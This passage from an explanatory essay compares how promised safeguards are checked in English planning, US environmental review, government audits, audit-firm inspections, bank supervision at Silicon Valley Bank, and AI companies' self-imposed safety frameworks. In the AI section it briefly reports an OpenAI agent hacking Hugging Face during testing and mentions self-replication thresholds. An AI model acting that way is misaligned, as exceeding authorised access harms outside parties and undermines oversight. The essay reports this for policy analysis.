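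The researchers are confident that they would have found the same pattern anywhere in England. Five councils are a small sample for that claim, especially since the study could only include councils that put the necessary documents online. Councils with orderly records may also supervise developers better, in which case the national rate would be lower. The tree count is probably too high as well, because many young trees at one northern estate looked healthy in late April but were dead by August.

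### What a visit can find

Every landscape management plan for these estates required contractors to collect the cuttings after mowing a meadow, which keeps the soil poor enough for wildflowers to compete with grass. The plans would have reassured anyone reviewing only the files, but the researchers found little evidence that contractors collected the cuttings on any estate. They were mowing some of the meadows every fortnight, like ordinary lawns.

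Other failures would have been just as hard to spot on paper. One landscaping firm had apparently run out of wildflower seed three-quarters of the way through a job and finished with a lawn mix. On another estate, somebody had put up the bird boxes upside down. A third developer had promised an orchard of local heritage apples. A report could have accurately stated that the developer had planted apple trees, but the nursery tags still on them showed common varieties such as Golden Delicious.

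Site visits have weaknesses too. The researchers needed the files to know what to look for, and they could not always tell who was at fault. A meadow that a contractor mows too often can look the same as one that the developer never sowed. A visit also can't show whether an official has been there before, which the Houston researchers could check in the Corps's files.

Some of the failures may have had mundane causes. Builders had installed only 32 percent of the bird and bat boxes planned for the inside of house walls. These boxes often appear on a different set of plans from the construction drawings, so the bricklayers may never have known about them. If so, councils could fix much of the problem by requiring, before approval, that the construction drawings include the boxes.

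Councils have the power to enforce these conditions, but they cut spending on planning by 43 percent between 2010 and 2021. According to Chapman and colleagues, most enforcement teams can do little more than respond to complaints, and few of their staff are trained to recognise a seed mix. A missing hibernation site for newts is unlikely to prompt many complaints. Chapman and colleagues mention enforcement action at one of the 42 estates.

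Maidstone council has tried employing an officer specifically to enforce landscape and ecological conditions, who visits sites and can serve formal notices on developers who breach them. After two years in the job, the officer was starting the council's first prosecutions of this kind, against developers who had ignored requests to replace dozens of dead trees.

Even a developer who installs every promised feature usually hands the upkeep to someone else. Many councils no longer take over the open space on new estates, so residents pay a management company or do the work themselves. On one estate in the east of England, the developer sent an information pack to the first house on the road, telling its occupants to organise their neighbours to look after a large nature area. The residents who took this on were all in their late sixties or older and had no ecological training. When researchers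 visited, the residents were preparing to clear ditches with a digger, although the ditches were part of a network for great crested newts, a protected species.

### Biodiversity net gain

England has since begun to require more ambitious promises. Under *biodiversity net gain*, an ecologist scores a site's habitats in "biodiversity units", and the developer needs an approved plan to raise the total by at least 10 percent. The rule took effect for major developments on 12 February 2024 and for small ones on 2 April, according to the National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024). Developers must secure all off-site habitats, and significant on-site ones, for at least 30 years, according to the Local Government Association's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) for Local Planning Authorities*. The government later announced an exemption for sites of up to 0.2 hectares.

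In England, a developer must look for biodiversity gains on the building site first and can go elsewhere only after exhausting the options there (Duffus 2025, *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview*). Demand for off-site units has been lower than expected. US wetland rules reverse the English order and favour off-site mitigation banks, whose sales the Army Corps of Engineers can suspend. An English council has no similar leverage over a developer who has sold all the houses.

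Chapman and colleagues expect councils to secure most on-site gains through planning conditions, the same tool that produced the results in their survey. The environment department gave councils no extra money specifically to monitor or enforce on-site gains and did not plan to check centrally how well they did this, according to Designing Buildings' *Risks to the long-term effectiveness of the biodiversity net gain scheme*. The government expects councils to raise some of the money by charging for the legal agreements that secure the habitats, but this won't help much with gains secured only by a planning condition.

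More recent assessments are also discouraging. The Institution of Environmental Sciences' *BNG in practice* (2025) warns that monitoring may not happen, especially on building sites, and calls for a dedicated regulator. Sophus zu Ermgassen, an Oxford researcher who has studied the policy closely, told Farmers Weekly that councils "were never designed to do this kind of monitoring". Checking whether a meadow has reached the promised condition is harder than counting bat boxes, and the checks must continue for 30 years.

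Suppose a site is worth 100 units before building starts, and the developer has to leave it worth 110. Construction spares habitat worth 40 units, and the developer promises to create another 70 on the site. If only half of the new habitat appears, the site ends up with 75 units, a loss of 25 percent instead of the promised gain of 10 percent. The developer would have to deliver 60 of the 70 units (86 percent) to avoid a loss.

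The survey's 53 percent is not a forecast for net gain, because the survey counted features instead of units, and in 2024 too few estates had been finished under the new rules to audit. The 30-year duty may also make some developers take more care. But the example shows that a 10 percent margin can absorb little failure when most of a site's value depends on habitat that does not exist yet.

### How a promise avoids a US impact statement

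In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they build, fund or permit. If a project is likely to have a significant effect, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, the most demanding kind of review. Otherwise it can write a shorter environmental assessment and issue a "finding of no significant impact".

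An agency can avoid writing a full environmental impact statement by promising mitigation. Suppose it wants to build a road beside a trout stream and predicts that muddy runoff would do significant damage. It adds settling ponds to the design, predicts that they will keep the damage below the threshold, and issues a "mitigated finding of no significant impact". The agency can do this before the ponds exist.

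In 1981 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which oversees the law, suggested that mitigation worked out during an assessment did not remove the need for a full statement. Its *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011) dropped that position and approved mitigated findings, provided that the agency or the applicant commits to the mitigation and there is a mechanism for ensuring that it happens.

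There is a good case for allowing this. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA does not oblige an agency to reduce the harm it finds. An agency could describe the damage to the trout stream in a thorough impact statement and then build the road without any ponds. The prospect of a shorter review gives it a reason to include them. The ponds would do the stream more good than a thorough statement would, but only if somebody builds them and makes sure they work.

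CEQ conceded in its guidance that a failure to carry out the promised measures "calls into question the basis" for the finding. It may then be too late to do much about the failure. CEQ advised agencies to consider a further review if they still had a decision to make about the project, and otherwise to take the failure into account when assessing similar projects in future.

### Who tracks the mitigation

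CEQ's 2011 guidance urged agencies to monitor mitigation in "important cases", and to check both that the work had been done and that it had the predicted effect. The guidance was not legally enforceable and let agencies judge which cases were important. It also left final responsibility for monitoring with the agency leading the project. When that agency was building a road itself, it would be checking its own promise, so even diligent monitoring would not count as verification.

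Practitioners had long complained that tracking was poor. CEQ cited a 2003 regional meeting where several panellists said that the people responsible for monitoring mitigation were "rarely identified or easily held accountable". Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA Mitigation* (2011) made similar criticisms and added that the public might not be able to see the results even when agencies did monitor them. Both sources give informed impressions rather than a count of promises kept, so they provide no American figure to compare with England's 53 percent.

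Practice also varies between agencies. The Federal Transit Administration makes regional staff responsible for tracking mitigation and makes its grants conditional on that mitigation, which gives the agency some leverage while it is still paying out money. After construction inspections in late 2000 raised concerns, the Federal Highway Administration and a state transport agency reviewed how the state was meeting its environmental commitments.

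### The monitoring rule that lasted seven months

For a short time, federal rules required agencies to plan how they would check mitigation. The Council on Environmental Quality's 2020 regulations told agencies to describe any monitoring or enforcement that applied to a mitigated finding. Its stricter *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2024), in force from 1 July 2024, required a monitoring and compliance plan if an agency relied on mitigation in its analysis and wrote it into the decision.

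According to Nossaman's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2024), the plan had to identify who would carry out the mitigation and who would monitor it. It also had to set a timetable and a standard for judging compliance, explain how the work would be funded and what would happen if nobody did it, and say how the public could see the results. As written, these requirements would have addressed most of the complaints from 2003.

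A federal court in North Dakota struck down the 2024 rule on 3 February 2025, holding that CEQ had no authority to bind other agencies. An appeals court later set that ruling aside as moot because CEQ had by then removed all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025. CEQ made the removal final in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The stricter 2024 rule applied only to reviews begun after it took effect, so few projects can have got far enough to test it.

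Agencies now follow their own procedures, and several have moved these from binding regulations into guidance. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* reports that the department rescinded about 80 percent of its regulations and moved most of them into a handbook. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected that Interior's new procedures omitted standards for mitigation. CEQ's advice to agencies, in Scarlett's *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), is not binding either. In it, CEQ tells agencies to put "efficiency and certainty over any other policy objectives".

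CEQ has also withdrawn its 2011 guidance on monitoring, according to its website, probably as one of the 18 memos it withdrew on 29 June 2026. The Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026) notes that CEQ may update and reissue some of them. An agency can still write mitigation into a permit or grant and enforce it under another law that gives it that power, as the Corps does with wetlands. But whether anyone monitors promised mitigation now depends on the agency and the other laws that apply to the project.

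Guidance on *categorical exclusions* also changed in April 2026. These are types of project that normally have no significant effect and therefore need neither an assessment nor a full statement. An agency can support a new exclusion by citing its past reviews of similar projects. Earlier guidance required the agency to confirm by monitoring that the predictions in those reviews had come true, but the new guidance drops this requirement, according to the Harvard programme. An agency could therefore approve a series of roads on the promise of settling ponds, never find out whether anyone built the ponds, and then cite those approvals as evidence that such roads do no significant harm.

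## Plans to fix problems found by auditors and bank supervisors

Auditors and bank supervisors record each fault they find, accept a plan to fix it, let the organisation keep operating in the meantime, and record when they consider the fault fixed. US environmental review mostly lacks this kind of record. US agencies carry out about three-quarters of the Government Accountability Office's recommendations within five years. Private audit firms have twelve months to satisfy their regulator before it publishes its criticisms, and Deloitte and Grant Thornton are among those that have missed the deadline. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 findings open, while its supervisors were still drafting an enforcement agreement.

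### What closes a government audit recommendation

GAO cannot order an agency to act. It makes a recommendation, the agency agrees or disagrees, and GAO tracks the recommendation until closing it under one of two labels, which GAO (2009) defined in a review of its recommendations to the Department of Defense. A recommendation was "closed-implemented" if the department had done everything GAO asked or had met the "spirit" of it, and "closed-not implemented" if later events had made it irrelevant or the department had no intention of acting on it.

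An agency can therefore end the follow-up by refusing to do the work, although GAO then records the recommendation as closed but not implemented. GAO made 3,099 recommendations to the department in fiscal years 2001 to 2008. By September 2009 it had closed 1,878 of them (61 percent) as implemented and about 380 (12 percent) as not implemented, and the other 841 were still open. Of the recommendations made in fiscal 2008, one to two years earlier, GAO had closed only 5 percent as implemented.

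Before GAO closes a recommendation as implemented, its staff must verify that the agency is adequately carrying out the action it reports, according to the procedures in GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Staff can interview officials, obtain documents, check the agency's databases or ask its inspector general. A senior executive and GAO's quality assurance office then review the decision. GAO does not count a partly implemented recommendation as implemented.

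This is verification, since GAO is independent of the agencies it audits, but most of it consists of reviewing documents. Staff do not have to repeat the original audit, and the procedures include no later check on whether the fault has come back. Some faults last for decades, such as the Army Corps of Engineers giving low priority to checking compliance with wetland permits.

GAO measures a recommendation's results separately from whether it was implemented, so a recommendation can count as implemented without any evidence that it helped. Staff can credit a recommendation with a benefit only if they show that it caused the benefit. In 2021, for example, GAO recommended that the Small Business Administration improve its oversight of pandemic loans. The agency added automated screening and checks against tax records, and in July 2025 GAO found that these had saved $16.6 billion by stopping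 ineligible or fraudulent applications.

GAO has an incentive to count recommendations as implemented, because it uses the implementation rate as a measure of its own performance and sets a target of 80 percent. The second review guards against closing recommendations too leniently, but it does less to stop auditors from recommending things that agencies will find easy to do.

### Why the rate rose from 70 to 77 percent

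GAO reported that agencies had implemented 70 percent of its recommendations within four years for fiscal 2024, and 77 percent within five years for fiscal 2025. Some or all of the increase may come from the extra year.

| Rate reported for fiscal year | Recommendations made in fiscal year | Years allowed | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
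| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows cover the same recommendations. Agencies kept working on them for another year, so the rise is not evidence that agencies have become quicker. On the old measure, the 2025 figure would have covered recommendations from fiscal 2021. GAO's summary of its results doesn't include a four-year rate for that group, so it is hard to tell whether the drop to 70 percent was temporary.

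GAO disclosed the change and justified it by saying that problems increasingly involve several agencies and take longer to fix. That may well be true, but agencies missed the 80 percent target even with the extra year.

GAO reported 5,767 open recommendations as of October 2025, including some addressed to Congress. It had closed more than 38,000 since fiscal 2002. The number open is a poor measure of agencies' progress because it also depends on how many new recommendations GAO makes. GAO made 1,173 in fiscal 2026, down 36 percent from 1,833 the year before. If that continues, the backlog could shrink without any agency acting faster.

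### A recommendation that FDA refused

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, also track their recommendations and close them as implemented or unimplemented. After the controversy over FDA's accelerated approval of Aduhelm, the health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of 24 drugs. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identified three with similar problems, all of which FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. For two of them, FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan.

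In 2025 the inspector general recommended that FDA define when its internal accelerated approval council must advise on a drug. FDA rejected this recommendation. The inspector general also recommended that FDA keep proper records of its meetings with companies, because some meetings about one drug appeared to be missing from the file. FDA agreed. On 18 May 2026 the inspector general closed the first recommendation as unimplemented and the second as implemented.

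This review therefore has a closure rate of 100 percent and an implementation rate of 50 percent. FDA accepted the recommendation about paperwork and refused the one that would have limited its discretion. The refusal may matter less now that two of the three drugs have left the market, but the confirmatory trial for the third is behind schedule.

FDA refused openly, but Paul (2026), a former assistant inspector general at the Department of Energy, warns in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* that agencies sometimes agree to a recommendation on paper with no plan to carry it out. The recommendation then stays open and looks like work in progress. Paul also blames leadership changes, a shortage of resources and vague recommendations for keeping recommendations open, since nobody can tell how to close the vague ones.

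Congress can make agencies act by holding hearings, passing laws or attaching conditions to their budgets, but Paul finds that it has become less engaged. Consistent with this, GAO's senior officials testified 46 times in fiscal 2025 against a target of 90, partly because committees held fewer hearings. Even a law may not bring quick results. GAO recommended that the Office of Personnel Management find and remove ineligible relatives from the health insurance programme for federal employees, and in 2025 Congress required a full audit of family members. GAO reports that the office had not completed the work by March 2026, though it had had less than a year to do so.

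### Twelve months to satisfy the audit regulator

Private audit firms face a firmer deadline. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. In each inspection report, it publishes the serious problems it found in individual audits. It initially withholds any criticisms of the firm's *quality control*, meaning the training, supervision and internal reviews that are supposed to keep audits sound. PCAOB explains that, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, these criticisms stay secret if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise the board publishes them.

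The firm submits an account of what it has done about each criticism. PCAOB staff evaluate it and make a recommendation, and the board decides. Staff will also comment on a draft, so the firm can find out what they expect. The burden of proof is on the firm, so if it cannot show that it has dealt with a criticism, the board can publish the criticism without proving anything new.

PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper that the board has not endorsed, describes which remediation efforts passed and which failed at 34 firms. Unsupported claims failed, such as one firm's assertion that all its staff exercised due professional care. Another firm said it had provided training but submitted no materials or attendance records. PCAOB staff also looked for signs that a firm had put its changes into practice. They faulted one firm because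 only two of the seven partners responsible for second reviews had attended the training on them. Another firm had adopted deadlines for planning its audits but missed them on most engagements.

Firms did better when they traced a fault to a specific cause and changed several things at once. For example, they might introduce a mandatory template, test staff after training, and review audits before issuing the report. Changes made after the deadline generally did not count.

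Staff consider the results of later inspections of the firm's audits, but these do not decide whether the board accepts the firm's response. Strong, well-documented changes can outweigh bad results, but a firm whose changes are badly designed cannot rely on good results to make up for them. This is partly reasonable, because inspectors see only a sample of audits and a new procedure may take more than a year to have an effect. But the board can therefore accept a firm's response, and keep the criticism secret, while the fault continues. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* describes the decision as a judgment about whether the firm made "sufficient effort and progress" in those 12 months.

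### Firms that fail repeatedly

Quality control faults often come back. According to the PCAOB staff paper, a firm's fix is far more likely to pass when the criticism is new than when it is repeated, and training alone rarely fixes a repeated fault. Repeated criticisms often concern second-partner reviews. Problems in individual audits recur too, and the PCAOB staff update on the 2024 inspections has a section on deficiencies that recurred between 2022 and 2024.

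In February 2025 the board published criticisms of Deloitte and Grant Thornton from their 2021 inspections. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for quality control issues* reports that this was the fourth time in a row the board had found problems with both firms' quality control. The headline mentions deficiencies at 16 firms but leaves out the firms that passed, so it does not give a failure rate. The staff paper also does not say how many of its 34 firms passed.

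These repeated failures suggest that the threat of publication is not enough to make a large firm fix its quality control within a year. The delay before publication may be part of the reason. The 12 months start only when the inspection report comes out, and negotiations over the remedy can then drag on. The public learned of Deloitte's failure more than three years after the end of the inspection year. A client reading the criticisms in 2025 could not tell whether they still applied, and publication came too late to influence how the firm ran its audits in 2022 or 2023.

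The latest inspection results are much better. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had serious deficiencies in 5 percent of the audits inspectors reviewed for 2025, according to Ho and Flook, in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. A year earlier, inspectors found such deficiencies in 18 of 30 audits at BDO, a smaller rival, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

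CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the firms have really improved or whether the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and favours deregulation, has brought the board under its control. The board has been under political pressure since early 2025, and Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, recommended abolishing it. Better audits and softer inspections would both lower the deficiency rate, and the post calls any answer speculative because the board's internal processes are not public.

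The board, most of whose members are new, plans to inspect each firm's overall quality control system instead of concentrating on faults in particular audits. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said inspectors would look at whether the whole system works, including governance, monitoring and remediation, Accounting Today reports. This could uncover causes that a review of single audits would miss. However, much of a quality control system consists of policies and records, and inspectors learn whether it works by looking at audits. If they look at fewer audits, they will find it harder to tell whether a firm has fixed its faults or only documented them well.

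### The findings at Silicon Valley Bank

US bank supervisors can issue binding orders and impose fines, but they usually start with a finding that requires the bank to correct a fault. They call this a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. These findings are confidential, so depositors do not normally know about them.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money after the bank lost heavily on its bonds. The Federal Reserve, which supervised it, reviewed its own work that April and published a list of the 31 findings still open at the end. The list leaves out four consumer compliance issues. Sorted by subject, the findings look like this:

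| Subject | Open findings | Marked "immediate" | Oldest opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 | 5 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity (ability to meet withdrawals) | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | 0 | August 2021 |
| Vendors and other third parties | 2 | 2 | February 2021 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |
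| Interest-rate risk | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| **Total** | **31** | **12** | |

The oldest finding had been open for three years and nine months, and 15 of the 31 had been open for more than a year. Five of the 12 findings marked "immediate" were more than a year old, including one about fixing security vulnerabilities that had been open for 33 months.

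Supervisors had issued SVB 54 findings since 2019, and more than half were still open when the bank failed. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* puts the bank's total at about three times that of its peers. The age of the older findings shows that the bank could keep growing while leaving faults uncorrected for a long time, although some faults take years to fix and 16 of the findings were less than ten months old.

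The Federal Reserve does not describe what evidence its examiners needed to close a finding, so it is unclear whether they retested the bank's repairs or relied on its documents. Some problems on the list grew while the original finding was still open. In June 2020, examiners issued a finding on the bank's control over who could access its computer systems, and in October 2022 they added four more on the same subject. They also issued a finding on the bank's management of vendors in February 2021 and another on the wider risk from third parties in January 2023.

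A supervisor can save effort by asking a bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem. Their confirmation would have been weak evidence at Silicon Valley Bank, because in May 2022 examiners issued a finding that required immediate attention about the effectiveness of its internal audit.

### Why supervisors did not escalate

Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors did not do enough even after identifying the bank's vulnerabilities. Part of the problem was that the bank's official ratings lagged behind the findings. On 2 November 2021 supervisors told the bank that its management of liquidity risk was below expectations and issued the six liquidity findings, but its liquidity rating stayed at "strong", the top grade, for another nine months.

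That autumn, supervisors also considered rating the parent company's governance as deficient. They decided they could not yet justify that rating, because a previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. They postponed it until they had examined governance more closely, and issued it in August 2022.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. No formal policy required this, but the pressure slowed them down and sometimes led them to do nothing. In 2021 staff told the company to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, but they dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

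The deficient rating in August 2022 meant that supervisors would normally take at least informal enforcement action. They began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an agreement to address the governance and liquidity faults. Several offices and a state regulator had to review it, and supervisors also considered waiting for the results of upcoming examinations. On 1 December, the supervisory team reported to senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, an eighth of their balances. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, nearly seven months after the rating.

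The PCAOB's rule would have handled this delay differently, because an audit firm still arguing with its regulator when the 12 months end has to show that it made enough progress by then. Staff at the Federal Reserve felt that the burden of proof had shifted from banks to supervisors, so each month of uncertainty favoured the bank. Bank supervisors could copy the PCAOB's deadline, but they can't simply copy its penalty of publishing the faults, because that could start a run on the bank.

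Supervisors were also short-staffed. Between 2016 and 2022, US banking assets grew by 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent. The bank's parent moved to a stricter supervisory programme when it passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but the Federal Reserve assembled the new team only afterwards. In December 2022, the team had 15 of its planned 20 people.

The Federal Reserve Board in Washington evaluates the regional reserve banks that carry out most supervision. It rated the San Francisco reserve bank's supervision "strong" or "effective" every year from 2018 to 2022, and in 2022 its staff praised the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank. Some of the staff who evaluated the reserve banks' supervision of large banks also took part in that supervision, so they were partly evaluating their own work.

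The review is a self-assessment and relies heavily on interviews held after the failure. The Federal Reserve also concedes that it is hard to judge how much the change in policy affected this bank. But the dates on the findings, the ratings and the draft memorandum do not depend on anyone's memory, and they show that the regulator knew of serious faults and had not yet imposed a consequence.

### Too many findings, or the wrong ones

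Only one of the 31 findings concerned interest-rate risk, which had caused the losses on the bank's bonds, and examiners issued it less than four months before the bank failed. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared this kind of examination to management consulting and argued that tougher supervision would not be enough unless examiners focused on the core financial risks that cause banks to fail.

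The list supports part of that argument. The bank could have corrected all 13 technology faults and still failed. But the six liquidity findings covered stress tests, limits and the contingency plan for raising money, which all affect whether a bank can survive a run. The bank had 16 months to act on them. Examiners spent much of their effort elsewhere and also failed to make the bank act quickly on the findings that mattered most.

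The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance directing supervisors of large banks to assess both forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators. US regulators have since put more emphasis on material financial risk.

Many US banks answer to two other supervisors, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which proposed stricter limits on findings in October 2025. They issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule also defines for the first time an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many enforcement actions. The practice must depart from prudent standards, and it must either be likely to materially harm the bank's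 finances, present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or have already done material harm.

OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) describes the agencies' proposed test for findings, which is somewhat easier to meet. An examiner could issue a finding if an imprudent practice "could reasonably be expected" to cause material financial harm under foreseeable conditions, had already caused such harm, or broke a banking law. The agencies adopted the rule with some modifications. Examiners can still comment on lesser weaknesses through a "supervisory observation", but under the proposal they could not treat an observation like a finding.

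The agencies cited Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. Critics replied that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that banks might now improve their short-term results while neglecting controls. The agencies said the first claim did not match their experience. Silicon Valley Bank's record suggests the critics have a point, since its liquidity findings were largely about plans, limits and tests, and examiners issued them well before the run. Those findings might well have met the proposed standard, because a liquidity failure directly harms a bank's finances, but the findings on technology and vendors would have been less likely to meet it.

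The rule does not bind the Federal Reserve, so it would not have applied to the Fed's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed has adopted comparable standards through guidance, though, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The OCC has also published its internal manual on findings for the first time, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes. But outsiders still can't see which faults a particular bank has left uncorrected.

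The new standards will make any future count of open findings harder to interpret. If examiners issue fewer findings, the number open will fall even if banks fix nothing. Banks are not required to correct a problem raised as an observation, so a problem ignored in this way would not appear on a list like the one the Federal Reserve published after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

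## Safety measures that AI developers set as conditions on themselves

A company that builds advanced AI usually sets its own safety conditions and judges whether it has met them, unlike Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors wrote the findings against it and decided when they were resolved. The AI company publishes a *safety framework*, a policy listing the safeguards it will have in place once its models can do certain dangerous things. It then decides whether its models have reached that point and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, has revised it eight times since September 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to keep risk acceptably low whatever its competitors did. METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does most of the outside checking, and it tests AI models with the companies' permission. Regulators in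 California and the European Union can now fine developers, but the first audits required by a US state don't start until 2028.

### If a model can do X, the company must have Y

A framework pairs a *capability threshold* with safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches one such threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The corresponding safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, include classifiers (software filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

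OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and also during development for models with "critical" capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra, which had crossed the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). This may be the clearest public case of a company stopping work because of a condition it had set itself. However, OpenAI both ran the tests and announced the result. It announced a slowdown eleven days later for a different reason. One of its agents (an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself) had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing, according to the following week's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

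When an AI developer commits to having a safeguard in place before it releases a model, the safeguard is formally a precondition for release, but the developer checks its own work and gives itself permission. After release, keeping the safeguard running becomes a condition of that approval.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who appoint directors. The board and trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting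 the trust, whereas an English developer who wants to loosen a planning condition has to ask the council. A change to Anthropic's policy can take effect on the day the company publishes it.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

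METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They make up 60 percent of the signatories. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise, because a company can do it without changing anything else it does.

Some of the 12 developers were late or allowed themselves exceptions. xAI published a draft for the Paris summit and planned an updated version within three months, but the finished framework is dated August 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.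 The IMF's board can similarly waive a borrower's missed target, but OpenAI would be granting the waiver to itself.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary. They did not create a body to check on the companies or a penalty for those that fell short.

### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version of its policy, usually with reasons. These are some of the changes that loosened or narrowed a commitment.

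| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests for dangerous abilities could be six months apart instead of three | Teams were running frequent tests at the expense of better ones |
| 2.0 | A model that could copy itself and survive on its own would trigger more testing instead of stronger safeguards | At the level first considered, these abilities did not call for ASL-3 |
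| 2.1 (March 2025) | Anthropic no longer promised to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Weapons makers are more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic no longer promised to keep risk acceptable regardless of its competitors | If careful companies pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
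| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI that speeds up research does not count as "dramatic acceleration" if overall progress stays level | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement |
| 3.4 | At least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, see the complete risk report | The company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive |

Version 2.2 narrowed what Anthropic's security had to achieve, and it took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The reasoning about insiders may well be right, since a weapons maker needs only a trick that defeats the filters. But anyone who compared Anthropic's security with its policy on release day would have used the narrower version.

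Other revisions tightened the policy. Version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review of a risk report and gave it a say in choosing the reviewer. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report, at least in general terms.

### What version 3 gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 splits this into a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

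The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model have security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal it. For itself, it promises to complete ambitious security research projects. It could complete all of them and still have a model that a foreign government can steal.

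Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies, which would make these promises hard to break or enforce.

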